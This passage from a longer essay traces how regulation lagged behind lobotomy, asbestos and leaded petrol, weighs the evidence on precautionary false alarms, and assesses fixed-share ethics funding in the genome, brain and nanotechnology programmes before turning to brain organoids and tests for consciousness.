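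The neurologist Walter Freeman and the neurosurgeon James Watts brought lobotomy to the United States in 1936. Six days after surgery, their first patient, Alice Hammatt, was agitated, disoriented and had trouble speaking, but Porfyri and Tarantili note that the operation was still considered a success. Freeman later said he had performed or supervised more than 3,500 operations. A government commission's report, the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's *Use of Psychosurgery in Practice and Research* (1977), gives a national estimate of 40,000 operations and dates most of them to the decade after 1945. Surgeons in England and Wales operated on more than 10,000 people between 1942 and 1954, according to *Family influence and psychiatric care*, a history of mental hospitals in Devon.

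Moniz shared the Nobel Prize in medicine in 1949. The Soviet health ministry banned lobotomy in December 1950, 15 years after Moniz's first operation. Soviet opponents had medical and ethical objections, but a political campaign to bring medicine into line with Pavlov's theories also helped them. American doctors largely gave up lobotomy during the 1950s without a ban, as reports of side effects accumulated and the first antipsychotic drugs gave hospitals another way to calm patients.

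### Why nobody stepped in

From 1938, American drug makers had to submit evidence of safety before selling a new medicine. Surgeons had no such duty, and anyone with a licence and a willing hospital could try a new operation. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's *Determination of the Secretary Regarding the Recommendation on Psychosurgery* (1978) stated that there was still no established procedure for judging whether surgery was safe and effective, although there was one for drugs and devices. It also said that nearly all psychiatric brain surgery took place in private practice, that only formal research could show whether the surgery worked, and that the federal institutes that could fund this research had no power over private practice.

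Surgeons therefore mostly judged their own results. The psychologist Elliot Valenstein, whose work the commission cites, found few systematic attempts to compare patients before and after surgery or to have someone with no stake in the outcome assess them. No one was required to follow patients for years. A British study published in 1961 reported that more than 40 per cent of patients had recovered or greatly improved, but *Family influence and psychiatric care* warns that it could not assess the long-term effects.

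The damage was also easy to mistake for a cure. *Psychiatric neurosurgery and the Theory of Mind network* lists apathy and loss of initiative among the common effects. Staff who wanted quieter patients would have recorded both as improvement, and hospitals in Devon reported benefits for staff as well as patients. People who knew of the loss evidently still thought the operation worthwhile. *Family influence and psychiatric care* quotes a contemporary admission that "every patient probably loses something by this operation, some spontaneity, some sparkle".

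They had some reason to think so, because the alternative was often a lifetime in an overcrowded asylum. *From lobotomy to connectomics* describes poor living conditions and a shortage of treatments that left doctors experimenting with methods such as insulin comas. After 1945 American hospitals also had to care for large numbers of disturbed veterans. Newspapers added to the demand. In June 1937 the *New York Times* reported on the operation under the headline "Surgery Used on the Soul-Sick". Patients had little say, since most doctors of the time thought the decision belonged to the doctor.

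Few of the conditions that led to the recombinant DNA pause existed for lobotomy. Lobotomists worked in many separate hospitals, had no common funder, and could point to suffering people whom a pause would leave untreated.

### Regulation after the decline

The operations that eventually worried American politicians were newer than the lobotomy. In the 1960s surgeons had begun to destroy small, precisely located spots in the brain, and in 1967 three Boston doctors suggested in a medical journal that such surgery might help prevent urban riots. Surgeons operated on three California prisoners in 1972. That year the psychiatrist Peter Breggin warned of a "return of the lobotomy" in articles that a member of Congress entered in the official record. Oregon passed the first comprehensive American law on this surgery in 1973. It required a nine-member board to approve each operation after confirming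 that the patient consented and that all conventional treatments had failed. California passed its own laws in 1974.

Oregon acted 37 years after Freeman and Watts's first operation, but only six years after the letter about riots. Legislators responded fairly quickly to a politically alarming use of brain surgery, after doing nothing about a much larger number of operations on patients with little political influence.

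At about the same time, a Michigan court considered a plan by doctors to destroy part of the brain of a man held as a "criminal sexual psychopath", to see whether he became less aggressive. Two review committees had approved the experiment before the lawyer Gabe Kaimowitz intervened. In July 1973, the three judges ruled that a patient confined against his will could not validly consent to anything so dangerous and uncertain. Lyria Bennett Moses could cite this ruling to show that judges can apply old principles to new techniques. But the courts had those principles throughout the 1940s, and no comparable ruling stopped the lobotomies.

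In September 1973 a senator proposed a two-year moratorium on psychosurgery in federally funded hospitals. His colleagues removed the proposal because they thought they knew too little to justify it, and the National Research Act of 1974 instead required a new National Commission to study the practice. The commission found that about 60 surgeons performed some 400 operations a year, and that four of them did almost half. Two independent teams examined 61 adults who had undergone one of four newer procedures. More than half had improved significantly, a few were worse, and none had serious impairments that the examiners attributed to the surgery.

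The results were better than the commission had expected, and largely because of them it recommended regulation rather than a ban. It said that only hospitals with a specially approved review board should operate, and that the board should check the surgeon's competence, the patient's consent and the plans for assessment before and after surgery. A national board would have to find that the procedure had a demonstrable benefit before it could be used on patients in mental institutions. Prisoners and people committed against their will would also need a court's approval. The members thought it unfair to deny such people a treatment that might help them simply because they were confined. They also wanted a national register of operations and penalties for hospitals that broke the rules.

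Sixty-one patients are too few to reveal rare harms, and because their surgeons had used newer methods, their results do not vindicate the lobotomies of the 1940s. In *The attempted revival of psychosurgery*, the lawyer George Annas found it astonishing that a commission set up to protect human subjects should promote a highly experimental procedure. He argued that its members reached their result only by redefining psychosurgery to include operations for pain. But they had included only operations that ease a patient's emotional response to pain, not those that block the pain itself. The charge of promotion is also weak, because the commission concluded that no procedure was yet safe and effective enough to count as accepted practice.

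The health secretary was due to reply by November 1977 and did so a year later. He saw no need for a new law, because the surgery was rare and its results seemed good, and preferred to help professional societies set up a voluntary committee. He promised regulations that would ban operations on children, prisoners and patients unable to consent, but only in federally supported programmes. The ban would have changed almost nothing, because his department was supporting no such operations and private surgeons, unlike most gene-splicing researchers, did not depend on federal grants.

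### Electrodes and a new field of ethics

The commission's 1977 report defined psychosurgery to include implanted electrodes and direct stimulation of the brain. In 1999, doctors in Leuven, Belgium, reported using deep brain stimulation, in which an implanted electrode delivers a steady current, for obsessive-compulsive disorder. The commission's guidance had covered the technique for 22 years. *Proceedings of the 10th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* reports that several countries' laws on psychiatric surgery now cover such stimulation too. These laws typically restrict which patients are eligible, require independent approval, and make hospitals keep records and report results, all of which the commission had addressed.

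Some laws were less useful. *International Legal Approaches to Neurosurgery for Psychiatric Disorders* mentions that Utah made it a crime to give anyone psychiatric treatment, including a lobotomy, to change their faith in God. The law addressed a fear of mind control that was common in the 1960s and 1970s, but not the careless record-keeping that had let lobotomy spread.

Professional guidelines for deep brain stimulation followed fairly quickly. A group of the doctors involved published minimum ethical conditions in 2002, three years after the Leuven report. In 2014 psychiatric and neurosurgical societies agreed on worldwide guidelines, which still classed the technique as experimental for every psychiatric disorder. The guidelines required a team from several disciplines, proof that other treatments had failed, long-term follow-up, and publication of the side effects in all patients. Moniz's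 first reports would have met almost none of these requirements.

Stimulators are also medical devices, so regulators have authority over them that they never had over lesion surgery. That authority is limited, however. In 2009 the US Food and Drug Administration allowed a stimulator for obsessive-compulsive disorder under an exemption for small groups of patients, which requires evidence of probable benefit but not proof of effectiveness. Implants also have to be maintained for years, while lesions do not.

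The founding of neuroethics, the study of ethical questions raised by brain science, is usually dated to a conference in San Francisco in May 2002, 67 years after Moniz's first operation. Doctors, lawyers and philosophers had discussed the subject long before it had a name, as the hearings of the 1970s show, but they had no permanent organization to examine the next technique. The field soon had its own professional society and journals.

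### A century of asbestos, half a century of lead

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013, is the largest collection of such delays. For the 14 case studies in the first volume, the agency asked specialists to identify the first credible scientific warning and trace what regulators and others did about it.

Commercial mining of asbestos, a fireproof mineral fibre, began in Canada in 1879. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that its dust was injuring workers' lungs and that a microscope showed the "sharp glass-like jagged nature of the particles". According to Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos*, nobody refuted her report or acted on it. In 1906 a London doctor told a government inquiry about a patient who said that the ten people working in the room when he started had all died,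 most at about thirty. The doctor added that conditions were said to have improved, and the inquiry left asbestos-related illness off its list of industrial diseases.

Government inspectors did not properly survey asbestos workers until 1930, when they found scarred lungs in 66 per cent of those who had worked with asbestos for 20 years or more. In 1931 Britain introduced the world's first asbestos dust regulations, 33 years after Deane's warning. They covered only parts of the manufacturing process, so builders and insulation workers, who often breathed more dust, had no protection. Between 1931 and 1968 the authorities brought two prosecutions. The government tightened the rules in 1969 and banned all asbestos in 1999.

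Gee and Greenberg blame part of the delay on what they call the "latency lacuna". Asbestos diseases take 10 to 40 years to appear. By the time researchers can measure the harm from one level of dust, factories have usually become cleaner. Their owners can then say that the findings apply only to past conditions, and disproving that takes another few decades.

By 1965, most experts accepted that asbestos caused a fatal cancer of the lining of the lungs, but the Netherlands did not ban it until 1993. A consultancy working for Greenpeace estimated that a ban in 1965 would have spared about 34,000 of the country's 52,600 expected victims.

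A warning about leaded petrol came before the industry existed. In 1921 Thomas Midgley of General Motors discovered that tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking. The following year the chemist Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would collect on busy streets. When the surgeon general raised the matter, Midgley replied that the company had considered it seriously, though it had no experimental data, and that the average street would probably be free of detectable lead. Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* describes how General Motors then paid for government animal tests on condition that its partner company could approve the reports before publication.

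In October 1924 five workers at one plant died within days, after hallucinations and convulsive paranoia, and New York banned leaded petrol. At a federal conference in 1925 the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public noticed. In 1926 the surgeon general's committee found no good grounds for a ban. The voluntary limit that followed equalled the highest lead content refiners were already using, and New York later lifted its ban. Kovarik estimates in *ETHYL* (2005) that 90 per cent of American petrol contained lead between 1930 and 1976.

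Needleman and Gee put the delay between Henderson's warning and the phase-outs in America and Europe at 50 to 70 years. The Collingridge dilemma explains only part of this delay. By the 1960s change was expensive because refineries and engines depended on lead. In 1925, however, change was still cheap, experts had already foreseen the harm, and refiners could have used alcohol instead. Henderson wanted the fuel kept off the market until it was proven safe, but the committee wanted proof of harm before stopping its sale. For decades afterwards, scientists paid by the industry did nearly all the research.

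Health concerns were only part of what ended the delay over lead in petrol. In the 1970s, American car makers began fitting catalytic converters to reduce smog, and lead ruins these converters, so the cars needed lead-free petrol anyway. The Oxford Lead Symposium notes that the Environmental Protection Agency added rules on health grounds in case someone invented a converter that tolerated lead, and that the industry fought these rules as far as the Supreme Court. Lobotomy also declined when a substitute arrived, and the American rules again came afterwards.

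### What a collection of late cases can prove

These histories show that people can ignore a good warning for decades, but not how often this happens. The agency's first volume included only missed warnings, so all its cases would involve late action whether lateness was common or rare in general. Editors and advisers again picked the topics for the second volume, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), with help from the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy of specialists in occupational and environmental health. Hindsight adds a further bias, because Deane's report stands out for being right and nobody has counted the equally confident reports from her time that were wrong.

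The agency knew of the problem and, before the first volume, had asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that proved unnecessary, but it received none that it considered suitable. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts for *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, and collected 88 cases that someone had described as overreaction. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 to 95 per cent) that the risk did not exist.

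Four of the 88 passed:

- **Swine flu:** the US campaign of 1976 to vaccinate the whole population.
- **Saccharin:** the American warning labels of 1977, based on a suspected cancer risk.
- **Food irradiation:** the US regulator's reluctance to allow it.
- **Southern corn leaf blight:** extra American planting in 1971 against a crop disease that did not return.

In about a third of the 88 cases the risk was real, and in another third the evidence was still unsettled. The rest were mostly alarms that no regulator had acted on, risks that critics had defined too narrowly, or choices between two dangers.

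Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced, but their figures show only that most published claims of overreaction are not confirmed when checked. The 88 cases came largely from a few books by critics of regulation, so they are not a fair sample of precautions, just as the agency's histories are not a fair sample of technologies. The test also favours precaution, because it never counts an unsettled case as a false alarm. If regulators had acted in all the unsettled cases and none of the risks had proved real, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to about 33, or 38 per cent of the 88.

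One unsettled case was the suspected link between mobile phones and brain tumours, which the agency had itself warned about in 2007, 2009 and 2011. In 2024, a review commissioned by the World Health Organization found that phones probably do not cause brain cancer. The definition also leaves out harm from alarms that regulators rightly rejected. No government withdrew the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine over the false claim that it caused autism, but many British parents stopped giving it to their children.

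Even genuine false alarms were not always foolish. In January 1976, soldiers at a New Jersey base were infected with a new flu strain similar to the one that killed tens of millions in 1918. The government set aside $135 million and vaccinated 40 million people. The epidemic never came, and the vaccinations led to some deaths. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of an outbreak. Officials thought it would then take too long to distribute, and the committee never properly debated the idea. Storing the vaccine would have been a smaller and more reversible step, of the kind Collingridge favoured.

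To measure how often guidance is late, someone would have to list technologies when they are new, record every serious warning, and follow them all for decades. Neither volume does this. The NIH's first precautions for ordinary *E. coli* might well count as a false alarm in such a study.

### The five dates

| | Lobotomy, United States | Asbestos, United Kingdom | Leaded petrol, United States |
|---|---|---|---|
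| Technical event | 1935 (Moniz); 1936 (first US operation) | 1879 (mining begins in Canada) | 1921 (discovery); 1923 (first sale) |
| First published warning | 1937 | 1898 | 1925 (private letter in 1922) |
| First guideline | 1973 (National Institute of Mental Health); 1977 (National Commission) | 1930 | 1926 |
| First binding rule | 1973 (Oregon) | 1931 (dust control); 1998 (ban) | 1924 (New York, later lifted); 1973 (federal) |
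| Day the rule applied | 1973, in Oregon only | 1932 (dust control); 1999 (ban) | 1924 (New York); late 1970s (federal) |

In 1973, the National Institute of Mental Health took the view that surgeons should treat psychosurgery as experimental and perform it only as research. A lasting, binding rule came 36 years after the first published warning about lobotomy, 33 years after the first about asbestos dust and 48 years after the first about lead. The asbestos figure understates the British government's delay, because inspectors barely enforced the 1931 regulations. New York banned leaded petrol less than two years after it first went on sale. If the ban had lasted, the delay for lead would be among the shortest on record.

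## A fixed share of the budget for ethics: the genome and brain projects

While lobotomy was common, few researchers had the money or the duty to study what it did to patients. The Human Genome Project, which sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003, was the first large scientific programme to fund research into its own consequences from its own budget. Its American funders reserved 3 per cent, and later 5 per cent, for research on the ethical, legal and social implications of genetics (ELSI). This is fixed-share funding, in which ethics or safety receives a set percentage of a research budget. The United States and the European Union later funded ethics research within their large brain projects. Some AI researchers want a third of AI research spending to go to safety.

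### How the share was set

In October 1988 James Watson, a co-discoverer of the structure of DNA and the new head of genome research at NIH, told a reporter at a press conference that part of the budget would pay for studies of the project's effects on society. He chose the figure of 3 per cent himself. American states had once sterilized people in the name of eugenics, and new tests might soon warn healthy people of diseases that no doctor could treat. Insurers and employers would want to see the test results. NIH invited the first applications for ethics grants in March 1989, the year before the project formally began.

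The Department of Energy, the project's other American funder, had no similar plan until Senator Al Gore challenged one of its officials at a hearing in 1989. Hanna (1995), a science policy consultant who reviewed the programme's early years, says Watson warned the department that if it did not pay for ethics, "Congress will chop your head off". The department agreed to set aside 3 per cent. NIH raised its own share to 5 per cent in 1991, and in 1993 Congress wrote "not less than 5 percent" into law, according to *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022).

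People still disagree about Watson's motives. *Grand Challenges in Global Health* quotes his later remark about the ethics programme, "It kept us from being attacked". Lori Andrews, a law professor who chaired the programme's working group in the mid-1990s, reported him saying that he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". But colleagues told Hanna that he believed in the work, and some of his decisions support that view. He insisted on a seat for Jonathan Beckwith, a biologist who was sceptical of the whole project, and he urged the group to go beyond its original role and seek money for trials of genetic testing.

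### Scholarship without a route into policy

Because the share was a percentage, the ethics budget grew with the science budget. NIH spent $1.57 million on ELSI in 1990 and $23 million in 2021. By 2014 the total had reached nearly $317 million across more than 480 projects (Benowitz, *Reflecting On More Than Two Decades Of The Elsi Experiment*, 2014). Most of the money goes to lawyers, philosophers, doctors and social scientists who propose their own topics, and in 2020 about 18 per cent supported training. The programme outlived the genome project, and in May 2026 the National Human Genome Research Institute, the part of NIH that runs it, proposed to renew its grants with only minor changes (NHGRI, *Renewal of Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI) Research (Clinical Trial Optional)*, 2026).

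Hanna's main criticism was that nobody had to act on the results. The grants produced books and journal articles, which few legislators read. In 1991 Congressman Bob Wise asked the director of NIH how a good legislative proposal from an ELSI study would reach Congress. She replied that the reports were available to everyone and that the health department would review any proposal that needed legislation. The next year, a House committee concluded that there was no process for turning the research into recommendations.

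The programme also had a working group of seven experts, which was supposed to develop policy options but had no authority over other agencies. In April 1991 the group asked the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law on job discrimination, to protect healthy people with genes that raised their risk of disease under its new disability regulations. The commission replied but adopted none of the recommendations. It accepted part of the argument only in 1995, in guidance that did not bind the courts.

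Grants were also slow to produce results. Once researchers had found the gene for cystic fibrosis, doctors had to decide whether to offer everyone a test for carrying it. The working group held a workshop in September 1990, NIH invited proposals for pilot studies in April 1991, and the funded teams began work in 1992. That August, Congress's research office published its report on the same question without the teams' results. By early 1993 the test was much cheaper and more accurate, and much of the debate had died down.

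Other gaps came from the choice of topics. The working group paid little attention to patents, partly because its members thought other NIH staff were handling them. NIH's attempt to patent gene fragments then became the project's first major policy dispute and contributed to Watson's resignation in 1992. Critics also noticed that the programme's first list of research topics left out whether the genome project deserved so much public money. The programme had an obvious reason to avoid that question, since its own funding was a share of the project's budget.

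Boyer and McEwen, in *Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)*, defend the programme's record. Both directed it for years, so they are well informed but hardly neutral. The cystic fibrosis studies came too late for Congress, but Boyer and McEwen point out that they formed the basis of a 1997 NIH conference, and that two medical societies used the conference's recommendations in their guidelines. They add that some research that critics dismissed as speculative, such as early work on altering embryos' genes, later informed the debate over gene editing.

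Dolan and colleagues also stress training. Before 1990, policymakers had very little research on the social effects of new technologies to use, and few people specialized in the subject. On gene patents, for example, the programme supported scattered studies for years but made little difference until it funded a centre at Duke University with enough legal, scientific and economic expertise. Dolan and colleagues report that ELSI findings informed a federal advisory committee's report, which became part of the evidence in a Supreme Court case. In 2013, more than 20 years after the dispute at NIH, the court ruled in that case that naturally occurring human genes cannot be patented.

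### Who had to listen

The working group's independence ended in a quarrel. Early in 1996 Francis Collins, Watson's successor, vetoed its plan for a book on behavioural genetics. Andrews resigned, saying Collins was interfering with the group's budget and statements. Collins denied silencing anyone but said the group could not be fully autonomous because it was not a free-standing commission. The sociologist Troy Duster, who replaced Andrews for a time, called the division between science and ethics absurd and asked, "What about 50:50?"

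A larger share of the budget would not have given the group more authority. An outside review at the end of 1996 found its mandate too broad for any single body and recommended moving policy work to a new committee in the health secretary's office. The remaining members resigned. Dolan and colleagues leave open whether Collins wanted to get rid of an awkward group or to give its policy role to people better placed to carry it out. Both may be true, since the new committee had better access to decision-makers and the group most willing to disagree with NIH no longer existed.

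Ethics research changed practice much faster when NIH could act on it directly. In 1995 the genome project's scientists realized that most of the DNA they planned to sequence came from one anonymous donor. They thought this was harmless, but ELSI researchers warned that if anyone identified the donor, the published sequence could expose the donor and close relatives to discrimination. Project staff drew up a procedure for recruiting more donors with proper consent, and guidance followed in 1996.

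The argument over stored tissue lasted longer. Laboratories had always assumed that they could study old samples without asking the donors if they removed the names. In 1995 a group the ELSI programme had helped convene recommended that researchers ask the donors for consent or obtain a waiver. Many scientists objected to the cost and delay, but the recommendations became the basis of many standard procedures. A later ELSI study found that most donors were willing to let researchers reuse their samples and simply wanted to be asked.

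NIH could make these changes in its own projects and policies, but rules for insurers and employers had to come from Congress.

### Thirteen years to a law on genetic discrimination

The fear that insurers and employers would use genetic tests against healthy people predated the genome project. Bioethicists had raised it in the early 1970s, when American states began screening Black citizens for the sickle-cell gene. In 1983 a presidential commission warned about the misuse of test results. That same year, researchers found a genetic marker for Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disorder that usually appears in middle age. The marker made it possible to predict the disease in people who still felt well. One of the researchers, Nancy Wexler, had lost her mother to Huntington's and later became the first chair of the ELSI working group.

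The group set up a task force on insurance in 1991, with members from the industry and patients' organizations. The Clinton administration's health care bill drew on the task force's 1993 report, but the bill failed. In 1995, members of Congress introduced the first federal bills devoted to genetic discrimination. A broader 1996 insurance law stopped group health plans from treating a genetic risk as a pre-existing condition, but it did not protect people who bought their own insurance or stop an insurer from charging a whole group more.

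The separate bills then stalled for over a decade. The Senate passed versions in 2003 and 2005 with no votes against, but the House leadership did not bring them to a vote. Business groups argued that there were few proven cases of discrimination and that existing law was enough. They had some evidence for the second claim. In 2001 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission used the disability law of 1990 to sue the railway company Burlington Northern Santa Fe for secretly testing the genes of workers who had claimed compensation for wrist injuries, and the company settled for $2.2 million.

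A settlement sets no precedent, however, so other workers still could not be sure that the disability law protected them. Supporters of a new law also argued that fear of discrimination did harm even if discrimination was rare, because people avoided useful tests and refused to join research. That was a better argument for the law than the few cases of discrimination were. It suggests that the law was late by the test that Lyria Bennett Moses's criticism implies, because existing law had left people in real uncertainty.

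Congress finally passed the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act in 2008, by 95 votes to 0 in the Senate and 414 to 1 in the House. It bars health insurers from using genetic information, including family medical history, to refuse coverage or set premiums, and bars employers from using it in hiring, firing or promotion.

| | Genetic discrimination, United States (federal) |
|---|---|
| Technical event | 1983 (marker for Huntington's disease); 1990 (genome project begins) |
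| First published warning | 1972 or earlier |
| First guideline | 1983 (presidential commission); 1993 (ELSI task force) |
| First binding rule | 1996 (group health insurance); 2008 (the Act) |
| Day the rule applied | 1997 (group health insurance); May 2009 (all health insurance); November 2009 (employment) |

The Act left large gaps. It does not apply to life, disability or long-term care insurance, although someone who learns they have a high risk of Huntington's disease has good reason to want all three. It also exempts employers with fewer than 15 workers and does not cover the armed forces. It protects people only against the use of genetic information, so someone who already has symptoms must rely on other laws. Some states have gone further, such as Florida, which stopped life insurers from using genetic tests in 2020.

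Benowitz, Boyer and McEwen, and Dolan and colleagues credit ELSI research with helping bring about the Act. Benowitz, Boyer and McEwen worked for the institute that paid for the research, and Dolan's centre depends on its grants. Their claim is plausible, because the task force had prepared the arguments and some of the policy options before the first bill appeared. But insurers, patients' groups and Congress's research office were also studying the question in the early 1990s, so it is hard to say how much later the Act would have come without the programme. A lack of research certainly did not cause the 13-year gap between the first bills and the Act.

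### Neuroethics on a smaller share

Zwart, Landeweerd and van Rooij's *Adapt or perish* (2014) traces how the EU began funding similar ethics research in 1994, partly on the model of the US genome programme. The BRAIN Initiative, the US programme to develop tools for recording and altering brain activity, also adopted the idea, but more slowly and without a legal minimum for ethics spending.

President Obama launched the BRAIN Initiative in 2013, and NIH formed a neuroethics working group for it in 2015. *The NIH BRAIN Initiative*, an overview of the programme, dates the first neuroethics research grants to fiscal year 2017. The brain project therefore took about four years to award its first ethics grants, whereas the genome project had invited applications for such grants before the project began. However, the brain project's working group is more directly connected to the science than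 the ELSI group was to policy. NIH asked it to consider the ethical risks of proposed funding areas and to examine selected applications. The group was still meeting in January 2026.

In 2018 the working group published eight guiding principles for researchers, which include putting safety first, protecting the privacy of brain data, watching for malign uses and anticipating how a device might affect a person's autonomy. Summarizing the principles in *Neurotechnology Governance in the United States*, Cabrera, Evereteze and colleagues (2025) also note the claim that advancing neurotechnology is itself an ethical duty because brain diseases cause so much suffering. That claim may be right, but it also shows that the working group's job was to guide the research, not to ask whether it should go ahead.

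A 2019 draft plan for the BRAIN Initiative called for neuroethics to receive 5 per cent of the budget, up from 1.8 per cent, and for every grant application to include a neuroethics section (UCSF Decision Lab's *NIH BRAIN Initiative Neuroethics Roadmap* (2019)). The final plan, the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *The BRAIN Initiative and Neuroethics* (2019), cites the genome law as its precedent and calls for NIH to raise spending over time, "with the aim of approaching 5 percent". Participants in a seminar at the Decision Lab, a research group in San Francisco, had discussed the draft and worried that grants tied to NIH's priorities would narrow the questions researchers study. They wanted other funders to support topics unrelated to health, such as the use of brain evidence in court.

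Fixing ethics funding as a percentage also means that it falls when the science budget is cut. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget* gives the programme's total as $680 million in 2023, $402 million in 2024 and $321 million in 2025. A constant 1.8 per cent share would have fallen from about $12 million to under $6 million in two years, although devices already in people's heads would still raise the same questions. Congress raised the total to $429 million for 2026, according to the Society for Neuroscience's *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS and CJS Appropriations Bills* (2026), but $195 million of that came from a ten-year supplement that has now ended. The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative* reports that 150 organizations asked for $468 million for fiscal year 2027 to make up the loss. If Congress kept only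 the programme's regular funding, about $234 million, even a full 5 per cent share would be roughly the same amount as 1.8 per cent of the 2023 total.

Most of the guidance so far is voluntary. Cabrera and colleagues searched for American policies on neurotechnology issued between 2013 and April 2024 and found eight documents. Seven made non-binding recommendations, and the eighth was a binding amendment to Colorado's privacy law. Their search used few terms and may have missed some policies, but the result resembles Hanna's finding about the genome programme 30 years earlier.

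The EU's Human Brain Project ran from 2013 to 2023 on about €607 million, roughly two-thirds of it from the EU. Ethics and society was one of its subprojects, alongside those that built brain models and computing platforms, with a budget set in each round of funding. A team at King's College London studied how people might use the results, and the Danish Board of Technology consulted the public. Scientists in the other subprojects served as "ethics rapporteurs" and reported problems from their own laboratories.

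In 2018, five years into the project, its ethics group published an opinion on military, intelligence and political uses of brain research. The EU paid only for civilian work, but armies can also read published results, and the group recommended that the EU look beyond the usual distinction between civilian and military research. The opinion was not binding outside the project.

### Safety research on nanotechnology

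The US National Nanotechnology Initiative, which has coordinated federal research on very small materials since 2001, is a useful comparison because it never had a fixed share for safety research. Its agencies spent about $35 million on health and environmental safety in 2005, or 3 per cent of the total, and around $100 million a year by the early 2010s, or 5 to 7 per cent. Safety research therefore reached and sometimes passed the genome programme's percentage without a legal minimum, though it had strong advocates. In 2008 the physicist Andrew Maynard, a leading researcher on the risks of nanotechnology, told Congress that safety should receive at least 10 per cent.

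| Programme | Share for ethics or safety | Sums |
|---|---|---|
| Genome research, NIH | 3%, then 5% from 1991; legal minimum since 1993 | $1.57 million in 1990; $23 million in 2021 |
| Genome research, US Department of Energy | 3% | $18.2 million in total by 1999 |
| Dutch genomics programme | 4% in 2001; 5% in 2004 | About €7.6 million of the €189 million granted in 2001 |
| BRAIN Initiative, NIH | 1.8% in 2019; aim of approaching 5% | At 1.8%, about $12 million in 2023 and $6 million in 2025 |
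| Human Brain Project, EU | No fixed share; set in each funding round | Whole project about €607 million |
| National Nanotechnology Initiative (safety research) | No fixed share; about 3% in 2005, 5–7% in the early 2010s | About $35 million in 2005; about $100 million a year in the early 2010s |

The nanotechnology percentages depend on what agencies count as safety research. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, checked the 119 projects that agencies had listed as safety research for 2006. It found that 22 of them, with about 18 per cent of the money, were not mainly about risk. A legal minimum would make relabelling more tempting, because an agency could meet the minimum by renaming work it already planned.

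Some of the nanotechnology money also led to guidance more directly than the ELSI grants did. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, a federal agency that studies workplace hazards, did part of the research itself and was already responsible for issuing recommended exposure limits. It published limits for ultrafine titanium dioxide in 2011 and carbon nanotubes in 2013. Neither is binding, because another agency makes the enforceable rules for American workplaces.

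## Brain organoids and the missing test for consciousness

Brain organoids are small pieces of brain-like tissue that researchers grow from stem cells. The main ethical worry is that they might feel pain. If they could, they would deserve some protection, but neuroscientists disagree about what would show this. Regulators can recommend a limit for carbon nanotubes because scientists can measure both the dust in a workshop and the damage it does to lungs. Nobody has a comparable measurement for pain in organoids, so more money or faster committees would not have removed this part of the delay in guidance.

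### Growing brain tissue

Most brain organoids begin as skin or blood cells from a donor, which researchers reprogram into stem cells that can become any tissue. *Ethics and Regulation of Human Brain Organoid Research* (Ishida, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) describes the next steps. Technicians detach the stem cells from their dish with an enzyme, spin them briefly in non-stick plates, and keep the resulting clumps moving on a shaker. With the right nutrients and chemical signals, the cells divide and arrange themselves in a pattern that resembles early brain development.

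The method dates from 2013, when Madeline Lancaster and colleagues in Vienna grew organoids with regions similar to the cortex, midbrain, hindbrain and retina. They made some from the cells of a patient with microcephaly, a condition in which the brain stays abnormally small. In these, cells that should have kept dividing turned into neurons too early, a mechanism mouse studies had not captured, according to *Advances in patient-derived brain organoid models and emerging ethical questions* (2026). Researchers have since fused organoids of different regions into "assembloids". They used one to watch neurons migrate abnormally in Timothy syndrome, a rare genetic disorder, and to test a drug that corrected the fault.

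Organoids are still severely limited. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Neural organoids*, a British report of May 2026, an organoid is typically the size of a lentil and contains several million cells. It has no blood vessels, so the cells at its centre starve once it grows beyond a few millimetres. Most organoids resemble parts of a fetal brain a few months after conception, although researchers have kept some alive for five years. The Transmitter's *Human brain organoids come of age* (2026) notes that the US government promotes organoids as an alternative to animal experiments while scientists are still trying to overcome such limitations. Growing organoids often still requires animals, because many laboratories use a gel made from mouse tumours. One mouse supplies enough gel for 64 to 192 organoids.

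An organoid's small size does not rule out that it could feel something. A honeybee has about a million neurons, and some biologists think bees may have feelings. In humans, the cerebellum contains most of the brain's neurons but seems to contribute little to consciousness, so the way neurons connect evidently matters more than their number.

### Waves, whiskers and a video game

In 2019 Cleber Trujillo, Alysson Muotri and colleagues in San Diego reported that cortical organoids, recorded over ten months, produced waves of synchronized firing that grew more complex with age. They then trained a computer model to estimate the age of premature babies from recordings of their brains. When they ran the model on recordings from organoids older than about 25 weeks, the results showed similar changes over time. This is weak evidence of experience, because the comparison used a few statistical features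 and even flies' brains produce synchronized waves. But the comparison did suggest a way to regulate organoids. At about the same time, the bioethicists Julian Koplin and Julian Savulescu proposed basing the rules on the age of the fetus an organoid resembles.

A living animal can supply the blood vessels that an organoid lacks. In 2018 researchers transplanted human organoids into the brains of adult mice, where blood vessels grew into them. In 2022 Sergiu Pașca's group at Stanford used newborn rats, whose brain connections were still forming. The human tissue grew to fill about a third of one hemisphere, and some of its neurons responded when the researchers moved the rats' whiskers. The group had altered the human cells to fire under blue light, and gave the rats water if they licked a spout while the light was on. After about two weeks the rats had learned to lick when the light came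 on, which meant that activity in the human tissue could guide their behaviour.

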